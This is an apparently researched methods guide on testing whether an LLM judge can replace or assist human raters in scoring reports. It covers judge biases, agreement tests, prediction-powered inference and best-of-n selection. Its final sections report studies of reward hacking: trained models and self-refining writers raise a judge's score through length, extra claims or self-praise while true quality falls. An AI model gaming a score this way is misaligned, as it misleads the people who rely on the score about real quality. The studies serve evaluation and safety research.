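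Professional writers and lay readers can have opposite preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), both groups chose between human and AI prose. When the AI was an ordinary model given a prompt, professional writers preferred the human text 83% of the time and lay readers 44% of the time. Lay readers often said they chose a text because it flowed well or was easy to follow.

After the researchers fine-tuned the AI (trained it further) on high-quality books, experts preferred its text 62% of the time, up from 17%, and lay readers 69%, up from 56%. A judge that always picked the AI text would have matched each group's verdicts at these same rates, so its agreement with experts would have more than tripled without any change in the judge.

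These comparisons involved only human readers, and there is less evidence on how LLMs judge style. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for storytellers, cites research that found the models of late 2023 couldn't evaluate fiction using tests designed for creative writing. This is weak evidence about current models.

Rubrics can also lead human raters to give more weight to form. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by LLMs and six by school students on a 100-point rubric, and gave the LLM essays higher totals. The paper attributes this to the rubric's narrower set of formal criteria, not to better writing in every respect. If a panel uses such a rubric, an LLM judge can match the panel's scores even if it can't assess style.

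### Usefulness to a particular reader

Experts and lay readers also differ about what is useful. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. Ten lay people per field compared the same pairs, and GPT-4 was the LLM judge.

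| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay readers | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |

Comparison with lay readers would have supported using GPT-4 as a judge, but comparison with experts would have raised doubts. Their explanations show that GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted short, plain answers that a client could take in. One psychologist noted that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 often missed, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

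Szymanski and colleagues give p < 0.0001 for the difference between experts and lay readers, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Every percentage for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4, which is consistent with 25 questions per field. If we count by question and pool the two fields, the judge matched lay readers on 40 of 50 and experts on 31 of 50, a difference that is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, or one question out of 25. The results for separate dimensions, such as 56% for accuracy in dietetics and 80% in mental health, come from about ten questions each.

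The direction is still believable, because Bavaresco and colleagues found the same pattern on graded ratings. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that it comes from training, since developers mostly tune models on lay people's preferences. An organisation that writes for both engineers and the public therefore needs a panel of engineers and a panel of lay readers, and should calculate the judge's correlation with each panel separately.

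### What judges overweight

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) lists features that can sway an LLM judge: the order of the answers, length, a confident tone, sentiment, signs of authority and the family of models that wrote the text. Some users try to counter these effects in the prompt. A typical prompt, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), tells the judge to ignore the length of the answers and their order. Such an instruction is easy to add, but users need to test whether it works.

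The best way to test whether a judge misses or overweights a feature is to change only that feature in a report, without altering the content, and have the judge score both versions in separate calls.

| Suspected preference | Edit |
|---|---|
| Length | Add paragraphs that repeat points already in the report |
| Formatting | Remove headings, bold type and bullet points, and keep every sentence |
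| Confident tone | Delete words such as "probably" where the evidence is weak |
| Authority | Put the name of a famous institution on the title page |
| Its own style | Have the judge's model reword a person's report without changing the content |

Padding a report or overstating its certainty should either lower its score or leave it unchanged. A person has to read the edited versions, especially the reworded ones, to check that no facts have changed.

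These tests need few reports, because each edited report is compared with its own original. Suppose padding raises the judge's score by an average of 0.6 points over ten reports, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8 / √10 = 0.25, so the effect is significant (p ≈ 0.04). A 0.6-point bonus for padding is large on a scale where the panel means have a standard deviation of 1.2. The organisation should also give a few of the edited reports to human raters. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* cites research that found such changes sway human raters too.

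You can test whether order affects a judge that compares reports in pairs by showing it each pair in both orders. If it picks the first report in both orders for 6 of 20 pairs, 30% of its verdicts depend on position.

A judge's preference for its own style is the hardest to establish. *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because the judge that scored its work showed a strong bias toward its own output. In *LitReview Arena*, by contrast, the Qwen judge moved each of the two Qwen systems up only one place among the nine AI systems. Its low ranking of the human drafts looks like a preference for AI writing in general, and Zhao and colleagues interpret it that way. But the human drafts may also have differed in length or layout, and only controlled edits could rule out those differences as the cause.

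When edits aren't practical, the organisation can remove the effect of length statistically. The partial correlation estimates how well the judge and the panel would agree on reports of equal length:

$$r_{JP \cdot L} = \frac{r_{JP} - r_{JL}\,r_{PL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{JL}^2)(1 - r_{PL}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{JP}$ is the correlation between judge and panel, and $r_{JL}$ and $r_{PL}$ are the correlations of each with length. Suppose that in the running example length has a correlation of 0.60 with the judge's scores and 0.30 with the panel means. The partial correlation is then

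$$\frac{0.40 - 0.60 \times 0.30}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.91}} = 0.29$$

So length would account for more than a quarter of the original 0.40. With twenty reports, the interval around 0.29 runs from −0.19 to 0.66.

Kumar used this method on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a report is to a reference text. For Cyclone Idai, BERTScore correlated negatively with completeness (−0.43). Longer reports tended to be more complete (0.53) and to have lower BERTScores (−0.45). Controlling for length weakened the correlation between BERTScore and completeness to −0.25, so length explained only part of it.

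A partial correlation can also remove too much. If longer reports are better because they contain more analysis, adjusting for length takes away some of what the judge got right. A controlled edit that pads a report without adding analysis avoids this problem.

### Testing dimensions on a small budget

Raters spend most of their time reading, so after 45 minutes on a report, giving two more scores takes only another minute or two. The organisation should choose the two dimensions that matter most to its readers and put them after the overall score on the rating form, so that they don't change what raters mean by overall quality. Raters still shouldn't see the judge's scores before giving their own. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it,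 even when it was wrong.

The judge should score each dimension in a separate call. The organisation should then compare the judge's correlation with the panel on each dimension to the human baseline for that dimension. It should also check whether the judge's accuracy scores correlate as strongly with the panel's clarity scores as with the panel's accuracy scores. If they do, the judge probably isn't assessing accuracy.

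Accuracy needs a standard other than the raters' impressions. Someone can pick five factual claims at random from each of the twenty reports and look them up. At five minutes per claim, that takes a little over eight hours. Reports with more false claims should get lower accuracy scores from the judge, and the check may show that the panel missed some errors too.

Testing the judge with planted errors costs even less, because the organisation already knows the right answer. A person makes two copies of each report. In one, they insert a single serious error, such as a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, a conclusion that contradicts the data or a citation to a source that says something else. In the other, they make a harmless change of wording in the same place. It is better not to use the judge's own model to invent the errors, since it may produce the kind it easily detects.

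Suppose the judge lowers its accuracy score by at least a point for 12 of the 20 copies with errors and for 3 of the 20 harmless copies. Its detection rate is 60%, with an interval of 36% to 81%, but given the 3 false alarms, some of the 12 detections are probably due to luck. The written assessments help show which ones, because a judge that found the error should be able to name it. A wrong figure doesn't make a report harder to read, so if clarity scores drop as much as accuracy scores, both reflect one general impression.

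The results should be broken down by type of error. A judge might catch nearly all the contradictions, which are visible in the text, but none of the false citations, which have to be checked against the sources. Repeating the test with the sources provided would show whether the judge missed those errors because it couldn't see them. A human rater who hasn't seen the original reports should also read four or five of the altered ones. If the rater misses the same errors, replacing people with the judge won't make detection worse, but the organisation will need a separate fact-check whichever it uses.

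## Deciding whether the judge may replace a rater or only assist

No particular correlation is a natural threshold for accepting the judge, so the organisation has to choose one. In the running example, a judge replacing one rater should reach 0.52, the correlation expected of another human rater, and a judge replacing all three should reach 0.67, the correlation expected of a second panel of three people. The observed correlation of 0.40 is below both, but its interval (−0.05 to 0.72) includes both.

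Two formal tests assess whether a judge can replace a rater. Both compare the judge with a single rater, so passing either one justifies replacing one panel member but not the whole panel.

### The alt-test

The alt-test, proposed by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leaves out each human rater in turn and compares whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

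Suppose three raters give a report a 5, a 7 and a 9, and the judge gives it a 6. Distance here means the root mean square gap from the two raters' scores that remain when one rater's score is left out.

| Rater left out | Remaining scores | Rater's distance | Judge's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 and 9 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Judge |
| 7 | 5 and 9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Rater |
| 9 | 5 and 7 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Judge |

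After doing this for every report, the organisation calculates two shares for each rater. One is the share of reports on which the judge was at least as close as the rater, and the other is the share on which the rater was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge "wins" against that rater if

$$\text{judge's share} > \text{rater's share} - \varepsilon$$

and the difference is statistically significant. The allowance ε is a non-inferiority margin, which means the largest shortfall the user will accept because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. They also correct the p-values for testing several raters at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, which means two out of three.

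The more reports there are, the smaller the share on which the judge must be closer than the left-out rater. With a margin of 0.15 and twenty reports, the judge would have to be closer on about 14 of them, for at least two of the three raters. With 100 reports, about 54 would be enough.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six LLMs from 2024 or earlier, using ten datasets. With plain prompts, no model passed on the MT-Bench conversations or the SummEval summaries. When the prompt included four examples with human scores, GPT-4o-mini's average win rate on SummEval rose from 0 to 77%. The researchers say the examples brought the judges' scores closer to the human distribution. A judge that fails may therefore only be using the scale differently from the human raters, and the organisation should try to correct this using other reports before rejecting the judge.

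In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on how language models work internally, three graduate students and a Gemini judge rated 50 items for completeness. When one student was left out, the judge was at least as close as that student to the other students' ratings on 89% of items, and the student was at least as close as the judge on 81%. The judge won against two of the three students, and the paper concluded that it could reliably substitute for human raters. It would have failed if it had won against only one. With three raters, the win rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two percentages are more informative than whether the judge passed.

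### A constant score can pass

When raters disagree as much as those in the running example, the alt-test, like mean absolute error, can reward a judge that gives every report the average score without reading it. If scores are bell-shaped, this constant score is closer to the other two raters' scores than the left-out rater's score is on about 54% of reports. With 100 reports and a margin of 0.15, such a judge would probably pass.

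The running example's judge does worse than this constant score. If its scores are spread as widely as one rater's, it is closer than the left-out rater on only about 47% of reports, even though its scores contain information about quality. A judge can raise its chances of passing just by avoiding high and low scores.

Something similar may have happened on SummEval. With a plain prompt, Mistral's model had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores but matched or beat the left-out rater on 62% of the items. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to some scores being much more common than others.

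They recommend a margin below 0.1 and more items when human agreement is low. That makes passing by luck less likely, but a constant score that really is closer more than half the time can still pass. A better safeguard is to run the constant score through the same test. If it also passes, the judge's pass is very little evidence that the judge can replace a rater.

### AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues take a different approach with AltRA-Test. They replace one human rating of each item with the judge's and measure how much the agreement within the panel changes. For a panel of three, the test works as follows:

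1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the reports.
2. Pick three human ratings of each report and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, $R_h$.
3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random for each report, with the judge's rating, and calculate alpha again, $R_m$.
4. Calculate the change in agreement and add the margin:

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = (R_m - R_h) + c\,(1 - R_h)$$

5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

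Here $1 - R_h$ is the disagreement among the human raters. The default $c$ is 0.1, so the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. In panels larger than three, replacing one rating has less effect, so the margin shrinks in proportion.

In the running example, alpha for the three raters is about 0.40 if they are equally strict. Disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so alpha may fall no lower than 0.34 with the judge on the panel. If the judge has no bias and its true correlation is 0.40, the expected alpha is also 0.34. This judge is at the limit, so it would pass only about 5% of the time, however many reports the organisation collected. The constant score would lower alpha to about 0.20 and clearly fail.

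A better judge needs fewer reports to pass the test. In simulations with known right answers, judges that were more accurate than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111, which is the basis for the guidance that about 100 items often suffice. A judge that is only as good as a person needs more. By a rough calculation for the running example, it would pass one time in six with 20 reports, 40% of the time with 100, and 80% of the time with about 300.

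The overall pass rate was 35%, or 47% with the best prompts, but pass rates varied widely between tasks. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. The test's verdicts can be checked on one of the image datasets, which has known right answers. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works, though sorting images into categories is very different from rating reports.

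### When each person rates only a few items

The alt-test requires the same people to rate all or a large share of the sample, which is often impractical with long reports. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each judged only ten pairs of texts, so a separate significance test for each person had almost no power. The researchers instead used the average share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the left-out person. This average estimates how the judge compares with a human rater but doesn't determine whether it may replace one.

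AltRA-Test needs at least three ratings of each item but doesn't require a record of who gave them. Eleven of the 20 datasets in Omar and colleagues' study would have been unsuitable for the older test. In their simulations, pass rates hardly changed when each person rated only one item.

An organisation could therefore get three ratings for each of 100 reports by having thirty colleagues rate ten each. Differences in how strictly they rate would lower the panel's agreement and widen the margin, so the organisation should assign the reports at random and state the panel's alpha with the verdict.

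### What a pass doesn't show

Neither test can detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters. Planted errors can reveal them.

A pass also means little when the human raters barely agree. AltRA-Test's margin grows with their disagreement, and in simulations even a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a case just below that level, in which two expert annotators labelled 90 items from research abstracts and agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17. The LLM judge agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with each other, so it did as well as a person on a task that people couldn't do consistently. Agreement between models was about 0.6, which would have looked reassuring without the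 human data. The planned next step is to redesign the labels and require adequate human agreement before testing any judge.

A judge can do well against a panel as a whole but badly against one group of raters within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed AltRA-Test with all raters pooled. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one LLM passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. An organisation with a separate panel for each audience can run the test on each panel, provided at least three of its members rate every report.

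### The judge as an extra rater

A judge that can't replace a person may still improve the average. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) studied automated scoring of students' written answers. It replaced one, then two, of the human raters with LLMs, always keeping at least one person to verify the results. The organisation can estimate how useful such mixed panels would be.

The table assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, that the organisation has removed any constant bias, and that the judge's score counts half as much as a person's. Accuracy is the squared correlation with a noise-free panel mean. For human raters, this equals reliability.

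| Who scores each report | Accuracy if the judge's true correlation is 0.40 | Accuracy if the judge is useless | Rater hours for 20 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.67 | 0.67 | 45 |
| Two people and the judge | 0.62 | 0.52 | 30 |
| Two people | 0.57 | 0.57 | 30 |
| One person and the judge | 0.49 | 0.32 | 15 |
| One person | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15 |
| The judge | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0 |

Replacing the third rater with the judge would save 15 hours and, if the correlation of 0.40 is right, lose little accuracy. But the interval from the twenty reports includes zero. If the true correlation is zero, including the judge would make the average less accurate than the two people's scores alone, even at half weight, and more so at full weight, where accuracy would fall to 0.42.

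### Correcting an average with human ratings

The organisation may need only the average quality of this year's 1,000 reports, not an accurate score for each one. A judge can help to estimate that average even if it is biased. The judge scores all 1,000, the panel rates a random sample, and the organisation uses the sample to correct the judge's average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI).

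Suppose the judge's average for all 1,000 reports is 7.4. The panel rates 50 of them, chosen at random, and gives them an average of 6.1. The judge's average for the same 50 is 7.2, which is 1.1 points too high. Subtracting 1.1 from 7.4 gives a corrected average of 6.3.

This simple version works well only with a good judge, because it brings all of the judge's noise into the estimate. The newer version, PPI++, adds a weight λ (lambda) for how much to rely on the judge:

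$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{H}_{50} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{1000} - \bar{J}_{50})$$

$\bar{H}_{50}$ is the panel's average for the 50 reports, $\bar{J}_{50}$ is the judge's average for the same reports, and $\bar{J}_{1000}$ is the judge's average for all 1,000. Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. If the judge's scores and the panel means have the same spread, the best λ is approximately their correlation. With λ = 0.40, the estimate is 6.1 + 0.40 × (7.4 − 7.2) = 6.18. This is slightly above the panel's average because the judge scored the 50 reports slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average.

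The gain is equivalent to having more human-rated reports. With $n$ human-rated reports out of $N$ and a correlation of *r* between judge and panel, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

For a correlation of 0.40, this is 50 / (1 − 0.16 × 0.95) = 59. For 0.80, it is 128.

| Method | Effective number of human-rated reports | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
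| Panel only | 50 | ±0.34 |
| PPI with λ = 1, correlation 0.40 | 42 | ±0.37 |
| PPI with the best λ, correlation 0.40 | 59 | ±0.31 |
| PPI with the best λ, correlation 0.80 | 128 | ±0.21 |

The judge's uncorrected average would have a margin of only ±0.08, but around a figure that is more than a point too high.

The panel has to rate a random sample of the reports, because if the raters pick the shortest ones and the judge overrates long ones the most, the correction will be too small. PPI also doesn't improve the scores of individual reports. Subtracting 1.1 from every score would help with a pass mark but wouldn't change the reports' ranking.

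Removing a judge's average bias is easy. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* adjusted its judges' scores to fit the workers' ratings, which reduced the average bias to almost nothing. Predicting the same average rating for every response, without using a judge, did about as well on that measure.

### Why high agreement doesn't protect a research claim

Researchers often validate a judge on a small sample, report good agreement, and then run significance tests on its scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* argues that this is never justified. It introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference (PPI) to nine common statistical tests.

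A small bias in the judge can create a false difference between systems. Suppose two systems write equally good reports, and the judge correlates at 0.90 with the panel but gives one system an extra 0.2 points for its style. The bias lowers the correlation across all the reports by less than 0.01, so the validation wouldn't reveal it. But a significance test on the judge's scores would show a difference between the systems 21% of the time with 100 reports from each, 73% of the time with 500 and almost always with 2,000, instead of the correct 5%.

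Such a bias also explains why, in the paper's simulations on five-point scales, false positives were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. The rate returned to normal only above 0.99. A noisier judge has the same bias, but the noise makes it harder for any difference to reach significance.

A researcher can check LLM judges against human raters and still draw a wrong conclusion from the judges' scores, as a demonstration with real data shows. It averaged the scores of six LLMs on 860 essays that students learning English had written on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, weighted kappa with the average of two human raters was 0.66, usually described as "substantial". The LLM scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), including in three of the six pairwise comparisons. But human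 raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The LLMs had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. With PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 different random samples of human ratings, the corrected test gave a significant result 5% of the time.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example with simulated data, a new prompt made an AI's feedback shorter and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge scored long texts too favorably, so its scores showed almost no difference (−0.08 points), even though its ICC with the human scores was 0.83. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human-rated items per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

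The software does not give corrected results with fewer than 15 human-rated items, and the paper recommends at least 30 for each group in a comparison. Twenty reports from four teams would provide only five per group.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's scores towards those of the human raters, so it also carries over the raters' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for human errors when their rates are known, but its method assumes that, for a given true answer, the raters' errors are independent of the judge's. This assumption would fail if the raters and the judge shared a taste for polished prose.

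### How good a judge has to be to save work

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human ratings and describes a judge below 0.2 as too poor to use. These thresholds correspond to correlations of 0.63 and 0.45. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.40, which falls below both.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* seems more encouraging because, by its formula, any correlation above zero reduces the number of human reviews needed. The table applies the formula to a study in which a panel would have to rate 100 reports without the judge's help, and the judge scores 1,000 reports.

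| Correlation | Squared | Human-rated reports needed | Rater hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 86 | 32 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 82 | 41 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 63 | 83 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 39 | 137 |

The two papers agree on the mathematics, since the formula behind this table is the one for the effective number of reports, solved for $n$. They differ in how much they rely on it. The formula applies to large samples with a known correlation. In practice, the organisation has to estimate λ and the judge's bias from the same few human ratings, which reduces the gain. In simulations with a squared correlation of 0.2, the formula predicted up to 25% more effective ratings, but the gain was only 6% in the worst case.

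Results on real data can be even worse. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* used prediction-powered inference (PPI) to estimate average ratings by workers, whose agreement was very low. The estimates were typically no more precise than those from human ratings alone, and the confidence intervals were wider.

A correlation of 0.40 can save some human reviews, but too few to design a study around. When a panel takes more than two hours to read one report, needing even 14 fewer reports may be worthwhile, especially if the judge has already scored everything. When ratings are easy to get, it is simpler to collect a few more. Scoring more reports with the judge helps little, because with a squared correlation of 0.16, the number of human-rated reports needed can't fall below 84, however many the judge scores.

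Human ratings help more where the judge is weakest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with 500 items on which the judge does well (a squared correlation of 0.8) and 500 on which it does badly (0.3). To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the cheapest plan has people rate 33 items of the first kind and 61 of the second. Having them rate 150 and 45 gives the same precision at twice the cost.

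### A decision for each use

| Use | The judge may work alone if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | It has ranked several similar systems as a panel did, and doesn't favour any one system | A panel rates a random sample of each system's reports, and PPI corrects the averages |
| Scoring single reports | It does as well as the rater or panel it would replace, on 100 or more reports, and rarely errs at the pass mark | People score the reports, with the judge as an extra rater at half weight once a larger check supports it |
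| Research claims | Never | A panel rates at least 30 random reports per group, and PPI corrects the tests. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, use the human ratings alone |

A judge's usefulness for ranking depends on whether it is biased for or against particular systems. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots on which people had a clear preference. Two judges were more efficient than people. They matched the human preference on 22 of the pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes to give a stable result. The other three judges failed to recover the human preference on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively at every sample size tested, so paying for more verdicts from judges like these is a waste.

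The organisation in the running example can't use its judge to rank teams until it records which team wrote each report.

The judge isn't ready to score individual reports on its own either, because the twenty reports don't show that it matches another rater. If the organisation wanted to claim that a training course had improved its reports, it would need human ratings from before and after the course. With a squared correlation of 0.16, the judge would add too little to justify the more complicated analysis.

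This judge is most promising as an extra rater. Before relying on it, the organisation should improve the prompt using spare reports, then check the judge again on 100 others. If the correlation is still 0.40, its confidence interval will be 0.22 to 0.55. Even if the true correlation is 0.22, two people plus the judge at half weight would be slightly more accurate than two people alone (0.58 against 0.57), so the judge could replace the third rater when a small loss of accuracy is acceptable.

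## Choosing or training on the judge's scores

The correlation from the twenty reports may no longer hold once the organisation uses the judge's scores to choose drafts, revise them or train the writer. Choosing among finished drafts is the least risky use, because the judge's errors only reduce the gain in quality. Revision and training are riskier because the writer can learn to exploit those errors.

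### Picking the best of ten drafts

Suppose a writer produces ten drafts of a report and the organisation keeps the one with the highest judge score. If the scores are jointly normal, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen draft's expected lead in the panel's ratings is only *r* times as large:

$$\text{expected gain} = r \times 1.54 = 0.40 \times 1.54 = 0.62$$

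In the running example, 0.62 standard deviations is about 0.75 points on the 1 to 10 scale. The panel would prefer the chosen draft to a random one about 67% of the time.

A perfect judge would always pick the draft with the highest panel mean and gain 1.54 standard deviations, or about 1.9 points. Human raters would also fall short of that. If three raters picked the draft they rated highest, a second panel would put it only 1.03 standard deviations above average, because part of its lead would be luck. One rater who read all ten drafts would gain 0.80. The LLM judge would therefore gain about three quarters as much as one rater and save seven and a half hours of reading.

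That estimate assumes a true correlation of 0.40. The interval from the twenty reports (−0.05 to 0.72) implies a gain between −0.08 and 1.10 standard deviations, so the judge could choose slightly worse than chance or as well as three people.

Under the normal model, selecting by a judge's scores achieves a share *r* of the gain from perfect selection. Landesberg's chatbot data fit this rule well when the correlation *r* is measured among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, and using its scores to pick the best of four answers achieved 21% of the possible gain. In a separate test of five judges, the share ranged from 19% for a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.23 to 69% for one with 0.70.

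The organisation's correlation of 0.40 comes from twenty different reports, and ten drafts of one report are probably more alike. If the drafts vary half as much in real quality and the judge's errors stay the same size, the expected gain falls from 0.75 points to 0.21. Landesberg also ran a small pilot with several answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts, using another LLM's ratings as the standard. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but choosing answers by the judge's scores captured only 2% of the possible gain.

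### Weaker agreement among the highest scores

Even under the normal model, an overall correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.25 in the top half of the judge's scores and 0.18 in the top tenth, because the scores vary less within those groups. The expected gain of 0.62 already includes this effect.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of 984 computational linguistics papers. For five of the six LLMs tested, the average correlation with human reviews was lower among accepted papers alone and among rejected papers alone than among both groups together. Human reviewers also agreed less with one another on accepted papers (0.21) than on rejected ones (0.41), although only 26 rejected papers had more than one review.

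The normal model fails when human ratings stop rising with the judge's score. Suppose the ratings rise more and more slowly, peak when the judge's score is two standard deviations above average, and then fall. The overall correlation can still be exactly 0.40. The table compares the expected gains, in standard deviations of the panel's ratings.

| Drafts | Perfect judge | Correlation 0.40, steady rise | Correlation 0.40, rise then fall |
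|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 0.33 |

With the second kind of judge, generating a hundred drafts is hardly better than generating ten, and generating a thousand is worse. The usual check would probably not reveal the problem, because only about 2% of reports score above the peak and a sample of twenty has a 37% chance of including at least one of them.

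Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a way to estimate the curve from items with at least two human ratings each:

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

Here $d$ measures how strongly the selection favours high scores, $A$ is proportional to the correlation, and $B$ is negative if the gain levels off. Including $B$ gave better predictions on new items than $A$ alone. However, the tests only went up to $d$ = 0.10, and picking the better of two drafts already corresponds to about 0.19. The method can give early evidence that the gain curve bends, but it can't predict the result of picking from a hundred drafts.

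The accuracy of these figures also depends on how closely real scores follow a normal distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared quality scores for 8,192 answers to each of several prompts with a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly at the extremes. The figures for a thousand drafts depend more on extreme scores, so they are less trustworthy than the figures for ten.

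### Revising or training until the score rises

A writer can raise a report's score from an LLM judge by improving the report, but it is often easier to add other things that raise the score, such as length or a confident tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes over-optimisation as relying so much on an outside signal that the training score keeps improving while actual quality eventually falls.

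Researchers first measured the effect on reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model in place of human raters. Its scores rose and then fell as optimisation against the first model continued. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found the same pattern with human evaluators. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but with a standard training method, human evaluations had improved by step 79 and then fallen severely by step 158.

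*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using an LLM judge that checked each answer against a rubric. Three stronger LLMs scored the answers separately with the same rubric.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores rose sharply while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. On the medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the rubric points that GPT-4o-mini newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, which agreed with the stronger judges on 92% of rubric points before training, this figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

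But training on the better judge still led to over-optimisation. The three stronger LLMs preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false, and the number of false claims rose too. These comparisons used LLMs rather than people as the standard, but LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is more convincing.

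Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight training runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. One model scored 42.8 on a medical test before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

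Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers. This is a problem for anyone who checks a judge by its correlation with human ratings, because rewarding such a feature also raises the judge's agreement with people on ordinary reports. A bias towards length could therefore help a judge pass the check and then be among the first things a writer exploits.

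Over-optimisation can also happen without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times, using feedback and scores from another copy of GPT-3.5. Three people rated each version. The judge's scores stayed high while the human ratings fell in the last round. People saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was smaller, and the human ratings were rising in the later rounds.

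A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap between judge and human scores also became insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. These are old models, but scoring each revision in a new conversation takes no extra effort.

### Evidence that following a judge can help

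Several projects did produce writing that people preferred. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM revise research papers to raise their scores on a rubric, which they had chosen because its scores predicted citations. They told the LLM to change only the presentation, not the results. Human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time.

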